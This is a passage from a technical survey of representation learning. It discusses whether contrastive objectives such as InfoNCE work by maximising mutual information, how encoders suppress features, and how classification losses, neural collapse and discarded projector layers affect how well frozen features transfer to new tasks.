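It is zero if the two are independent. If a network can reliably find the right partner among many candidates, the two views must have a good deal of information in common, and InfoNCE makes this precise. With *K* candidates in the line-up, counting the partner, and independently drawn negatives,

$$I(X;Y)\ \ge\ \log K-L$$

If every line-up were like the one above, the bound would be log 3 − 0.50, or about 0.60 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The bound cannot exceed log *K*, which is about 4.85 for a batch of 128. Lowering the loss raises the bound, but this does not show that contrastive learning produces good features because it maximises mutual information.

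*On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) tested that conclusion on handwritten digits cut in half, with the top half as one view and the bottom half as the other. After training, a linear probe predicted the digit from the representation of the top half alone. A linear probe on raw pixels scores about 85%, and small networks trained with labels reach about 94%.

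Their first encoders were invertible by design, so one can always compute the input from the output. Such an encoder loses no information, whatever its weights, so the mutual information between the two halves is already at its maximum before training and stays there. Both the InfoNCE estimate and the accuracy of the probe still rose during training, so an increase in mutual information cannot explain the improvement.

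The team then trained the same kind of encoder to make classification as hard as possible for a linear classifier. The classifier did significantly worse than on raw pixels, although the mutual information was still at its maximum. Similarly, a compressed image file contains everything in the picture, but few people would expect a linear classifier to do well on its bits.

Encoders that could discard information did so. They started out close to copying their input, which preserves everything, and the researchers added a little shared noise to both halves so that discarding anything would reduce mutual information. The encoders became steadily harder to invert as they trained, apparently because they suppressed part of the noise, and the probe performed better.

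Tighter bounds did not help either. The function that scores a pair, called the critic, is just an inner product in the formula above, but it can be a network of its own. A more flexible critic can only tighten the bound. Tschannen and colleagues compared three critics, using InfoNCE and a second estimator known as NWJ. Under NWJ the most flexible critic gave the tightest bound, but its representations were barely better than raw pixels. The simplest gave the loosest bound and better representations. (Under InfoNCE all three were close to the ceiling of log *K*, so that estimator could not show a difference in tightness, but there too the flexible critic gave the worse features.)

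A likely reason is that a flexible critic can match views even when the encoder lays out its features awkwardly. When the critic is a plain inner product, the encoder itself has to place matching views close together and non-matching views far apart, an arrangement that a linear probe can use. Tschannen and colleagues accordingly suggest that InfoNCE succeeds as a method for learning distances. They also point to speech models that learned better when the negatives came from the same speaker, which violates the independence the bound assumes.

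The result about critics was found on half-digits, a very small test bed, and might not hold for larger systems. The point about invertible encoders holds at any scale because invertible maps preserve mutual information, whether they arrange the features in a useful way or a useless one.

### A case where more mutual information did help

Darlow and Storkey (2020), in *DHOG*, used the same kind of objective but reached what seems to be the opposite conclusion. Their network sorts images into a fixed number of groups (ten for CIFAR-10), and training maximises the mutual information between the group labels of differently altered copies of an image. They argue that because average colour is easy to compute and survives many alterations, the network starts sorting by colour early in ordinary training and never finds a better grouping.

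DHOG gives the network eight heads in a fixed order. Each head is trained to produce labels that agree across views but share as little information as possible with the labels from earlier heads. If an early head sorts by colour, a later one has to sort by something else. After training, Darlow and Storkey keep the head whose labels have the highest normalised mutual information between views, which requires no class labels.

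On CIFAR-10, the groups matched the true classes for 66.6% of images, against 57.5% for the same network without the term that keeps the heads apart. The gain was smaller on the twenty broad categories of CIFAR-100 (26.1% against 20.2%) and much larger on photographs of house numbers (45.8% against 14.3%), although the runs on house numbers varied a lot. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 41.7% to 37.7%. Another head of the same network grouped the images better, reaching 43.1%, but it did not have the highest mutual information.

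Both findings can be true because the two kinds of output leave different amounts of room for improvement. An invertible encoder keeps all the information in its input, so its mutual information is already at the maximum. Only the arrangement of its features can still improve, and mutual information doesn't measure that. Ten labels can carry at most log 10, or 2.30 nats, and how much they carry depends on how the network groups the inputs. A low score means that the labels change from view to view or that some groups are nearly empty, and a better optimum fixes these defects. Arrangement hardly matters for the labels because renaming them is the only reversible change.

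However, this no longer helps once a grouping reaches the maximum score of 2.30 nats. Ten equally common colour groups that survive every alteration would score as high as ten equally common kinds of object, so the objective doesn't favour the objects. The CINIC-10 result may be an example, since the highest-scoring grouping was less related to the classes.

### Optimal encoders that ignore a feature

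Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that the InfoNCE loss can also be equally low whether or not an encoder suppresses a given feature. They say that an encoder suppresses a feature if its outputs have the same distribution whatever value the feature takes. For example, an encoder that suppresses shape produces the same distribution of vectors for circles as for squares, so no head could tell the two apart.

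The proof considers a line-up with an unlimited number of negatives. Apart from a constant, and with *x*<sup>−</sup> for a randomly drawn negative, the loss then splits into two terms:

$$\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)-f(x^+)\|^2\;+\;\mathbb{E}_{x^+}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x^+)^\top f(x^-)/\tau}$$

The first term is zero when partners get identical vectors. Wang and Isola had earlier proved that the second term is smallest when the vectors are spread evenly over the unit sphere.

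Suppose that several independent features, such as colour and shape, determine each image. Suppose also that each feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the encoder's output, and that the alterations never make two different images look alike. An encoder that outputs only the colour gives partners identical vectors, because they have the same colour, and its outputs cover the sphere evenly. This minimises both terms. An encoder that outputs only the shape also minimises both, so the two encoders are equally optimal, but each is useless for identifying the feature it leaves out.

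Ten colours cannot cover a sphere or distinguish one image from hundreds of others, so the proof leaves open how much suppression happens with real features. To find out, Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on Trifeature, a dataset by Hermann and Lampinen of images that vary in shape, texture and colour. They used SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, without its recolouring step, which would have destroyed the colour feature. The encoders differed in temperature and in how strongly training concentrated on difficult negatives.

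Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss made fewer errors on colour and more errors on shape and texture. Among seven encoders trained on photographs with handwritten digits pasted over them, those with a lower loss were better at recognising the digits and worse at recognising the objects behind them. With the easiest negatives, a linear probe recognised the objects less accurately after the encoder was trained than before.

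Part of these correlations may reflect the training settings. For a fair comparison, the researchers computed every loss at a temperature of 0.5, including for encoders trained at other temperatures, so only the encoders trained at 0.5 had optimised the loss used to rank them. The correlations are a good reason not to choose between differently trained encoders by their loss, but they do not establish that lowering the loss within a single run makes shape harder to read.

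At high temperatures the encoders represented colour well and the other two features badly, and at low temperatures the reverse was true. A second theorem in the paper suggests why. If all the images in a line-up share a feature, that feature doesn't help find the partner, and every optimal encoder for such line-ups suppresses it. A low temperature concentrates training on the negatives most similar to the given view, meaning those that match it in the features the encoder already uses. The encoder then has to learn new features to find the partner, but training also does less to preserve the old ones.

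### Taking the shortcut away

Robinson and colleagues wanted the encoder to learn new features without losing the old ones. Their method, implicit feature modification, makes each comparison harder by subtracting a small amount ε from the partner's similarity and adding ε to the similarity of every negative. In the earlier example, with ε = 0.1, the partner drops from 0.9 to 0.8 and the negatives rise to 0.6 and 0.2, so the loss increases from 0.50 to 0.68. Because the partner's lead is smaller, the encoder can lower the loss by using another feature. Training minimises the average of this harder loss and the ordinary one, so the old features remain useful.

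On Trifeature, the method improved how well colour, shape and texture could all be read from the representation, at all three temperatures tested. Gains elsewhere were smaller. Accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet rose from 80.4% to 81.1%. On chest scans of patients in a lung-disease study, the representation explained 61.5% of the variation in one measure of lung function, up from 56.6%, but improvements on some other outcomes were not statistically significant.

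A later paper, *Learning the Unlearned* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2024), confirmed that the method helps on Trifeature, where it raised accuracy on shape from 0.81 to 0.99. But the method did worse than plain SimCLR on images that held a CIFAR-10 photograph in the three colour channels and an unrelated handwritten digit in a fourth. Its accuracy on the photograph's class was 0.11, compared with 0.29 for SimCLR and 0.10 for guessing. Both methods identified the digit almost perfectly. When one feature is this easy to use, making the comparison slightly harder evidently isn't enough to make the encoder learn others.

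Zhang and colleagues instead apply the principle of the second theorem directly. They train one encoder, sort the images into clusters by its representations, and train another encoder on line-ups whose negatives all come from the same cluster as the given view. The features learned so far do little to distinguish images within a cluster, so the new encoder has to rely on others. After three stages, they join the outputs of all the encoders into one representation. The combined representation predicted the photograph's class with accuracy 0.87 and the digit with 0.99. The method requires one encoder per stage and makes the representation three times as long.

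They tried the same procedure on CLIP, a widely used model that learns by matching photographs to their captions. CLIP gives nearly the same representation to a rabbit facing left and a rabbit facing right. On MMVP, a benchmark made of such pairs, the larger of two CLIP models scored 20.0% on average, and 32.6% after three further stages. Its score on orientation and direction, the category that includes the rabbit pair, fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. Category scores move in steps of a fifteenth, so the drop is probably only three questions, but there is no sign that the procedure fixed CLIP's difficulty in telling the two rabbits apart.

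### Which features are stable enough to keep

In Robinson and colleagues' proof every feature comes through the alterations intact. Real alterations damage some features more than others, and Luthra and colleagues use that fact to work out which ones an encoder keeps. Their main theory is for a close relative of InfoNCE. It has no negatives, and rules out giving every image the same output by a constraint called whitening: each of the *r* output numbers must have mean zero and variance one, and no two of them may be correlated. Subject to that, training makes the outputs for two views agree as far as possible:

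$$\max_{F}\ \sum_{j=1}^{r}\mathbb{E}\big[F_j(X^{(1)})\,F_j(X^{(2)})\big]$$

Here *F*<sub>j</sub> is the *j*-th output number, and *X*<sup>(1)</sup> and *X*<sup>(2)</sup> are the two views.

The derivation begins with any rule *g* that gives a view a score, for example for how red the hair looks. The two-view operator *T* replaces that score with the average score of other views of the same photograph:

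$$(Tg)(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[g(X^{(2)})\mid X^{(1)}=x\big]$$

If the alterations don't change hair colour, the new score is nearly the same as the old one. If they recolour every view at random, the average redness of the other views is about the same for every photograph, so the new score is nearly constant.

For certain rules, the operator does nothing except shrink the score by a constant factor. These are its modes, written ψ<sub>j</sub>:

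$$T\psi_j=\lambda_j\,\psi_j$$

The factor λ<sub>j</sub> measures how stable a mode is from view to view. It is 1 if the mode has the same value in all views of a photograph, and 0 if one view doesn't help predict the mode's value in another. The modes are uncorrelated, and any score is a weighted sum of them.

An output that computes a given mode adds that mode's λ to the objective. Because the outputs must be uncorrelated, the encoder cannot use the same mode twice, so the best encoder computes the *r* most stable modes, once each. It may also mix them with one another, which makes no difference to a linear probe. The calculation so far uses no labels and no downstream task.

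A task comes in only afterwards. For a yes-or-no task with equally common labels +1 and −1, the average label for each view is again a score, which we can write as a weighted sum of modes. If a single view always determines the label, the squared weights add up to 1, and each squared weight is the share of the task that lies in that mode. Recoverability, *B<sub>r</sub>* from the opening section, is the total share in the modes that the encoder keeps.

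Suppose there are three modes with stabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the encoder has room for two. The names of the tasks are only for illustration:

| Task | Share in mode 1 (kept) | Share in mode 2 (kept) | Share in mode 3 (dropped) | Recoverability | Directional spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.056 |
| Hair colour | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The encoder keeps modes 1 and 2 and scores 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 on its objective. Keeping modes 2 and 3 instead would raise the recoverability of hair colour from 0.2 to 0.95, but would score only 0.9 on the objective. Optimising the proxy better therefore moves the encoder away from the pair of modes that suits this task.

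The last column describes how well a task's two classes separate. Draw a line through the average representation of each class. The directional spread is the variance of the two classes along that line, added together, divided by the squared distance between the averages. For whitened representations, Luthra and colleagues prove that it depends on recoverability alone:

$$\text{spread}=\frac{1-B_r}{2B_r}$$

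For smiling this gives 0.1/1.8 = 0.056, and for hair colour 0.8/0.4 = 2.0. This means the averages of the smiling and unsmiling faces are six standard deviations apart, while those of the two hair colours are only one apart, so the hair colours overlap heavily. Variation among the faces in other directions, however large, does not affect a smile detector.

Recoverability also limits how badly a simple classifier can do with few labels. Suppose it has *m* labelled examples of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the nearer average. Its expected error is at most

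$$1-B_r+\frac{r-B_r}{m}+\frac{1-B_r}{1-B_r+2mB_r}$$

With ten examples per class, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.22 for smiling. For hair colour it gives a number above 1, which guarantees nothing. Keeping more modes (a larger *r*) never reduces recoverability, but it increases the middle term, so the classifier may need more labels to benefit.

Luthra and colleagues extend the selection rule to simplified versions of several other view-matching methods, but not to InfoNCE. Still, their theory is consistent with the earlier proof, in which colour and shape both have the maximum stability of 1 and the encoder has room for only one of them. When modes tie for the last place, stability doesn't determine which one the encoder learns, so the outcome depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

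### The test on faces

To test the theory on the 40 attributes in CelebA, Luthra and colleagues trained two encoders on its face photographs, one with the whitening method W-MSE and one with the related method VICReg. They also used three encoders that other groups had pretrained on ImageNet. They split the CelebA training photographs into two halves of 81,385, estimated each attribute's recoverability on one half, and used the formula to predict the directional spread on the other. The predictions closely matched the measurements over more than two orders of magnitude.

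The agreement confirms that the estimates hold up on new photographs. It provides little evidence about whether training selects the most stable modes, because the formula is an exact identity for whitened representations and the researchers whitened the representations before measuring.

In a comparison that addresses that question more directly, the researchers estimated the stable modes from pairs of views, without labels, and checked how much of each attribute's recoverability those modes accounted for. For the encoders pretrained on ImageNet, a few hundred modes were enough, and the median discrepancy was below 0.05. For the VICReg encoder trained on faces, the modes took up 2,046 of the 2,048 dimensions, so close agreement was inevitable.

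The error bound held in every case tested, and attributes with higher recoverability did have lower error. For telling men from women, the bound was 0.49 with one example per class and 0.16 with 500. These bounds are loose, but the best of three earlier bounds was 138 with one example per class, far above the maximum possible error rate of 1.

This experiment's settings also show how knowledge of the tasks gets into training that uses no labels. Luthra and colleagues kept at least 20% of each face image when cropping, instead of the usual ImageNet minimum of 8%, to preserve more of the facial structure. According to the theory, a choice like this changes which modes are stable, and therefore which attributes survive.

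### When one representation can serve every unaffected task

In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) worked out when a representation keeps everything that the alterations leave unaffected. They sort all possible inputs into groups, putting two inputs together if they are equivalent under the alterations. The alterations leave a task unaffected if all inputs in the same group have the same correct answer. These groups serve the same purpose as the task-relevant states of Meng and colleagues, but they are defined by the alterations instead of a list of tasks.

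The theorem gives three conditions under which a linear probe can solve every unaffected task perfectly and also learns as well as possible from few labels:

- A linear classifier can tell from the representation which group an input belongs to.
- All inputs in a group have the same representation.
- The representation has at least as many dimensions as there are groups, minus one.

Together, the conditions are necessary and sufficient. The third is the least obvious. Suppose the groups are cats, dogs, oranges and lemons, and the representation places them at the four corners of a square. A linear classifier can pick out any one group, but it cannot separate two opposite corners from the other two, the same difficulty as with the red square and the blue circle earlier. With three dimensions, the groups can sit at the corners of a pyramid with a triangular base. A plane can then separate any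 set of corners from the rest, so a linear classifier can solve every yes-or-no task.

The second condition is what saves labels. If all members of a group look the same to the probe, one labelled example settles the whole group. With *N* groups and *n* labelled examples, the worst-case expected error of an ideal encoder is

$$\left(1-\frac1N\right)^n$$

For 200 examples, that is 13% with 100 groups and 82% with 1,000. Stronger alterations merge more inputs into each group and so leave fewer groups, which means the remaining tasks can be learned from fewer labels. When Dubois and colleagues trained four encoders on a small version of ImageNet, with alterations at 25% to 200% of the usual strength, the probe needed fewer labels as the alterations got stronger. The theorem does not cover tasks whose answers the alterations change, such as identifying hair colour after recolouring.

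Dubois and colleagues also found that a lower contrastive loss went with higher accuracy under a linear probe, across 80 encoders trained with various settings but the same alterations and number of negatives. Robinson and colleagues had found the opposite for shape and texture. However, their encoders differed in exactly the settings that determine how hard it is to pick out the matching view, and they scored each feature separately, while Dubois and colleagues looked at ordinary object classes. It seems reasonable to trust the loss only for comparing runs of the same recipe on a task whose labels the alterations preserve.

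The condition on dimensions also mattered in practice. Enlarging the representation from 512 to 2,048 dimensions raised accuracy on the small ImageNet from 45.8% to 47.6%. On the full ImageNet, a modified SimCLR with 8,192 dimensions reached 67.7%, compared with 65.1% for the original with 2,048. The researchers attributed most of that gain to the larger size.

No practical representation comes close to fully meeting the condition, because real photographs fall into an enormous number of groups. The condition is also stricter than anyone needs, since it covers every way of assigning answers to the groups, including countless tasks that nobody would set. An encoder with a few thousand dimensions has to leave out some unaffected tasks, and the theorem does not determine which. In the theory of Luthra and colleagues, the encoder leaves out tasks that depend on the less stable modes, even if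 they matter to a later user.

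## ImageNet classifiers: better accuracy, less transferable features

The labels in supervised classification determine which differences between images a network can ignore, as the alterations do in contrastive learning. The standard ImageNet task has 1,000 classes, and training on it doesn't reward a network for telling one sports car from another, since both are labelled "sports car". This doesn't matter if the network is only used to assign those 1,000 labels, but developers often remove the last layer of an ImageNet classifier and reuse the rest for other problems, such as recognising car models or bird species. Classification is then a proxy objective, and a classifier that is more accurate on ImageNet can have features that are less useful for the new problem.

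### Nine losses for one network

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the same network, a ResNet-50, on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight times each. The last layer of such a network computes a score *z*<sub>k</sub> for each class *k* from the features below it. The usual loss, softmax cross-entropy, compares the score of the correct class *y* with all the scores:

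$$L=-\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{k}e^{z_k}}$$

Three of the alternatives keep this loss and add regularization, such as a penalty on large scores or dropout, which switches off random features during training. The others change the scores, the targets or the formula. Cosine softmax, for example, scores each class by the angle between the image's feature vector and the class's weight vector, ignoring their lengths. Squared error compares each score with a fixed target.

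Seven of the eight alternatives beat softmax on ImageNet by a statistically significant margin, with accuracies of 77.5% to 77.9% against 77.0%. The researchers then froze the networks and used their features to classify images from eight other datasets, both with a linear probe and by finding the most similar training images (nearest neighbours). With the linear probe, softmax was best or tied for best on seven of the eight datasets. The table gives accuracies in per cent for three of the losses. Cars has 196 models of car, Birdsnap 500 species of bird, and Pets 37 breeds of cat and dog.

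| Loss | ImageNet | Cars, linear probe | Cars, nearest neighbours | Birdsnap, linear probe | Pets, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0 | 60.3 | 28.9 | 55.4 | 92.0 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 36.7 | 19.0 | 45.4 | 91.1 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 | 21.8 | 84.7 |

Choosing between the first two networks by ImageNet accuracy would gain 0.9 points on ImageNet but lose 23.6 on Cars. Results were similar for a second architecture, Inception v3, where cosine softmax gained 0.3 points on ImageNet and lost 26.4 on Cars.

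### How tightly a class is packed

Kornblith and colleagues trace both effects to one property of the features: the better losses pull the images of each class into a tighter cluster. They measure this with an index of class separation. The cosine distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their features. The index compares its average within classes with its average over the whole dataset:

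$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}$$

Suppose there are two classes of two images each, and images from different classes are 1 apart on average. If the two images within each class are 0.5 apart, the within-class average is 0.25, because the index also pairs every image with itself, at distance 0. Half of all pairs are within a class, so the overall average is (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625, and *R*<sup>2</sup> = 1 − 0.25/0.625 = 0.60. If the two images are only 0.1 apart, the averages are 0.05 and 0.525, and *R*<sup>2</sup> rises to 0.90. The classes are now easier to tell apart, but a later task that has to distinguish the two images within a class must rely on a smaller difference between them.

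Of the nine losses compared on ImageNet, softmax had the lowest class separation, 0.349. Cosine softmax reached 0.641 and squared error 0.845. Across all nine, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

Nine losses differ in many ways besides class separation, so a sweep within a single loss is better evidence. Like InfoNCE, cosine softmax divides each similarity by a temperature τ. Suppose the correct class leads each of the other 999 by 0.1 in similarity. At τ = 0.01, this is a lead of 10 in the score, and the network gives the correct class a probability of about 96%. At τ = 0.05 the lead is only 2, and the probability is below 1%. To get back to 96%, the similarity lead has to grow to 0.5, which requires features much closer to the class's weight vector. A higher temperature should therefore produce tighter classes, and it did:

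| Temperature | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9 | 0.236 | 62.9 |
| 0.02 | 77.0 | 0.358 | 58.5 |
| 0.04 | 77.6 | 0.562 | 45.1 |
| 0.08 | 77.6 | 0.770 | 25.7 |

At a temperature of 0.02, cosine softmax has the same ImageNet accuracy as ordinary softmax, almost the same class separation, and a similar result on Cars. Most of the difference between the two losses in the earlier table therefore seems to come from how tightly they pack the classes. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 packs the classes more tightly with no further gain in ImageNet accuracy, but the network loses nearly 20 points on Cars.

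ImageNet accuracy can improve without tighter classes. Training on more heavily altered copies of the images, known as stronger data augmentation, raised the softmax network's accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7% but changed class separation little.

The damage also depends on whether the later task uses the same classes. When Kornblith and colleagues discarded the ImageNet head and trained a new one on 40,000 images, softmax features performed worst and tightly clustered features did much better. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the ImageNet classes, cosine softmax scored 24.8% and softmax 21.8%. Pets was the only dataset where somewhat tighter clusters consistently helped, and 25 of its 37 breeds are ImageNet classes. Translating an ImageNet classifier's predictions into breed names gives 71.2% accuracy on Pets. The researchers describe the tight features as overfitted to the pretraining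 classes rather than to the pretraining images.

### Fine-tuning hides the difference

The gaps between losses almost vanished when Kornblith and colleagues fine-tuned the networks, including their encoders, on each of the eight datasets. On Cars, softmax and cosine softmax both reached 91.3%, and squared error reached 91.4%. Averages over all eight datasets ranged from 85.1% to 86.4%, with softmax at 86.2%. Much of the remaining spread comes from SUN397, a collection of scenes, on which cosine softmax scored 56.9% and softmax 63.4%. Without SUN397, cosine softmax averages 89.1% and softmax 89.5%.

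A comparison of the networks layer by layer helps to explain this. The researchers measured whether corresponding layers of two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. Layers in roughly the first two thirds agreed closely whatever the loss, and consistent differences appeared only from about the thirteenth of the network's 16 blocks. Fine-tuning changes these late layers a great deal, so it can replace much of what the choice of loss had affected. (Taking features from an earlier layer avoids the affected part altogether, and *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) finds intermediate layers of vision transformers more robust when new data differ from the pretraining data.)

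The mismatch therefore matters most to people who keep the encoder frozen, for instance to search a collection by similarity or to serve many tasks from one set of stored features. It also matters more when the new task requires distinctions that the old labels ignored. Chest X-rays, which look nothing like ImageNet photographs, are an extreme case. With frozen features, softmax was significantly better than every other loss at detecting four of five conditions and tied for best on the fifth. For an enlarged heart, softmax scored 76.2, cosine softmax 70.0 and squared error 64.9, where guessing would score 50. Fine-tuning would be the better choice for such images, and earlier work found that ImageNet pretraining was no more accurate than training from scratch on this dataset.

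### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho described the extreme form of this tightening in 2020 and named it neural collapse. Late in training, all images of a class approach the same point, the average of their class. The class averages spread out as symmetrically as possible, so three classes form an equilateral triangle and four form a regular tetrahedron. The weight vectors of the head line up with these averages, and classifying an image amounts to finding the nearest average. If the collapse were complete and extended to new images, *R*<sup>2</sup> would be 1 and no head could distinguish between images of the same class, such as two sports cars.

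Large classifiers don't reach full collapse. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that in the original measurements, the variance within classes was about a ten-thousandth of the variance between them on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but the ratio was above 1 on the hardest ImageNet task. Collapse is thus a matter of degree, and recent work has tried to control how much a network collapses.

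One reason to want some collapse is that a system may need to notice when an input belongs to none of its classes, which is easier when the known classes form compact clusters. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, try to get both benefits by assigning them to different layers. They put a small module called a projector between encoder and head and freeze its weights in the symmetrical arrangement just described, which encourages collapse there. In the encoder, they discourage collapse with an extra loss, computed over a batch of *N* images whose features *z* all have length one:

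$$L_{\text{reg}}=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\min_{i\ne n}\|z_n-z_i\|$$

The loss grows without limit as any image approaches its nearest neighbour. Halving one image's distance to its neighbour adds log 2, or 0.69, to that image's term in the loss, whether or not the two belong to the same class.

Harun and colleagues trained several networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested their frozen features on eight other datasets. Their modified version of VGG17, an older convolutional network, had an average transfer error of 41.9% with features from the encoder and 66.4% with features from the collapsed projector, compared with 49.5% for an unmodified VGG17. The modified network was also better at detecting unfamiliar images, and its error on the original 100 classes was only slightly higher, at 12.6% instead of 12.2%.

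But the improvement in transfer may have had less to do with collapse than the method's name suggests. The researchers had also replaced batch normalization, which rescales features using statistics of the training data, with a method that doesn't depend on other images. When they put batch normalization back, the transfer error rose to 52.0%, slightly higher than the unmodified network's. The replacement did reduce collapse, but it may also have helped because ImageNet statistics don't fit the new datasets. Reduced collapse also doesn't easily explain the results for a small vision transformer. Its encoder's within-class spread, relative to the spread between classes, more than doubled compared with the unmodified transformer, but the transfer error only fell from 52.7% to 52.6%. For ResNet18, the improvement was in between, at 1.7 points.

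Another way to set the degree of collapse is to mix the ordinary contrastive loss with a supervised one, which treats different images of the same class as matching pairs. Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, worked out where the images end up for any weighted average of the two, assuming the representation has enough dimensions. The optimal arrangements form a family with a single parameter δ, which runs from 0 (each class is one point) to 1 (all images are equally far apart). For two classes of two images, the similarities are:

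| δ | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.83 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Only the labels affect the arrangement at δ = 0, and they have no effect on it at δ = 1. In their experiments, transfer was best with moderate variation within classes. This agrees with a 2023 finding, cited in *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026), that preventing collapse "to a certain extent" during pretraining improves transfer.

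### A result in the other direction

*Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos et al., 2026) argues that collapse helps transfer. It proposes losses that bring networks closer to collapse, and NONL is the most successful of them. NONL scales the features and the class weight vectors to length one, then compares each class vector's similarity to an image of that class with its similarity to images of other classes. The paper also tests NormFace, which is essentially cosine softmax, and ETF + DR, which fixes the head in the symmetrical arrangement from the start.

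The second column of the table shows how far apart images of the same class lie, so a lower value means more collapse. The last two columns show the average result over eight datasets and the accuracy on Cars, both with frozen encoders.

| Loss | Distance within a class (CIFAR-100) | Average transfer | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1.05 | 67.0 | 25.9 |
| ETF + DR | 0.61 | 54.6 | 9.8 |
| NormFace | 0.06 | 68.7 | 29.7 |
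| NONL | 0.06 | 70.7 | 38.1 |

Two of the most collapsed networks transferred better than softmax, which contradicts the earlier ranking. But ETF + DR also produced tighter classes than softmax and transferred far worse, so the degree of collapse does not predict transfer here in either direction. Koromilas and colleagues measured collapse on networks trained on CIFAR, not on the encoders in the transfer test, which further weakens the link between collapse and transfer.

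Another problem is that the softmax baseline of Koromilas and colleagues reached 25.9% on Cars, while Kornblith and colleagues' baseline reached 60.3%, although both were ResNet-50s and their ImageNet accuracies were only 1.6 points apart. Some difference in training or testing evidently had a larger effect than the choice of loss. Temperature might also explain part of the disagreement about cosine losses, since even in the older experiments cosine softmax beat ordinary softmax on Cars at a temperature of 0.01. The new results are a good reason to doubt that collapse always harms transfer, but they don't overturn the finding that it harms transfer to tasks that require fine distinctions. Koromilas and colleagues list as a limitation that collapsed representations may not separate subclasses of a training class well.

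### Which variation a later task needs

This is difficult partly because an overall measure of spread does not distinguish variation that interferes with a task from variation that another task could use. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti, 2026) separates the two by comparing the total variance within a pair of classes with the part of that variance along the line joining the class averages. This is the same idea as the directional spread in the face experiments.

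The four coloured objects from the opening section show the difference. The full encoder outputs colour and shape, placing the red objects at (1, 1) and (1, 0) and the blue ones at (0, 1) and (0, 0). The colour averages, (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), are a distance of 1 apart. Each colour class has a variance of 0.25, so the total spread is 0.5 (the sum of the two variances divided by the squared distance between the averages). All of that variance comes from shape and lies at right angles to the line between the averages, so the spread along the line is zero. The merging encoder, which outputs only colour, has zero spread on both measures. Ranking the encoders by total spread would therefore favour the merging encoder, even though it separates the colours no better.

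Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti found that self-supervised encoders behave more like the full encoder. During training, variance along the class-separating lines fell sharply, while total within-class variance could remain large. They also proved that if an encoder has very little directional spread for each of two independent, balanced yes-or-no tasks, their class-separating lines must be nearly perpendicular, as colour and shape are in the example. One representation can then serve both tasks with little interference. Ordinary classifier training also compresses the directions that the training labels don't use, which a new task may need.

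*How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives which classes a classifier will keep apart when those classes were absent from training. The theory covers a two-layer network after a single training step, which is a much simpler case than a fully trained ResNet. With two training classes, what the network learns about an input *x* depends on the product β<sup>⊤</sup>*x*, where β points from the average of one class towards the average of the other.

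Suppose a network learns to separate trucks from dogs, each picture consists of two numbers, and the two classes differ only in the first, so that β = (1, 0). Now add three new classes with these averages:

| New class | Average picture | β<sup>⊤</sup>*x* |
|---|---|---|
| Vans | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |
| Buses | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.8 |
| Wolves | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 |

The learned part of the features separates wolves from vans and buses, but it is the same for the average van and the average bus because both fall on the truck side. Only the network's initial random features can distinguish those two. New classes that are more similar to the training classes are therefore easier to separate if they resemble different training classes, but harder if they resemble the same one.

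Yoo and colleagues tested the practical implications on standard image collections, including images of cars and birds. New classes usually formed better clusters when the training classes came from the same domain. Adding related classes to the training set improved the clusters, but adding unrelated ones did not.

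## Discarded layers: the best features are often not at the output

The results of Kornblith and colleagues suggest that a developer can avoid much of a loss's influence by taking features from an earlier layer. This is standard practice in self-supervised learning. Developers put a few extra layers, called a projector, between the encoder and the loss during pretraining, then delete the projector and keep the encoder.

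### Why anyone would delete trained layers

The practice of discarding the projector came out of the search for better benchmark results. It looks odd at first because a view-matching loss acts on the projector's output, which should therefore be the representation least affected by cropping and recolouring. If this stability makes a representation good, discarding the projector removes the best one.

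In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) measured how much discarding the projector improves accuracy. They put a three-layer projector on a ResNet-50, trained the network with several self-supervised methods, and fitted a linear probe at every layer. ImageNet accuracy was up to 30 percentage points higher at the encoder's output than at the end of the projector. With a vision transformer, the gap between layers was as large as 20 points.

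They attribute the gap mainly to a mismatch between the pretraining task and the later one. A standard inequality from information theory helps to show how this could work. Let *H*<sub>ℓ</sub> be the complete output of layer ℓ, which the network computes from the output of the layer before, and let *Y* be the correct answer for some later task. Then

$$I(H_\ell;Y)\le I(H_{\ell-1};Y)$$

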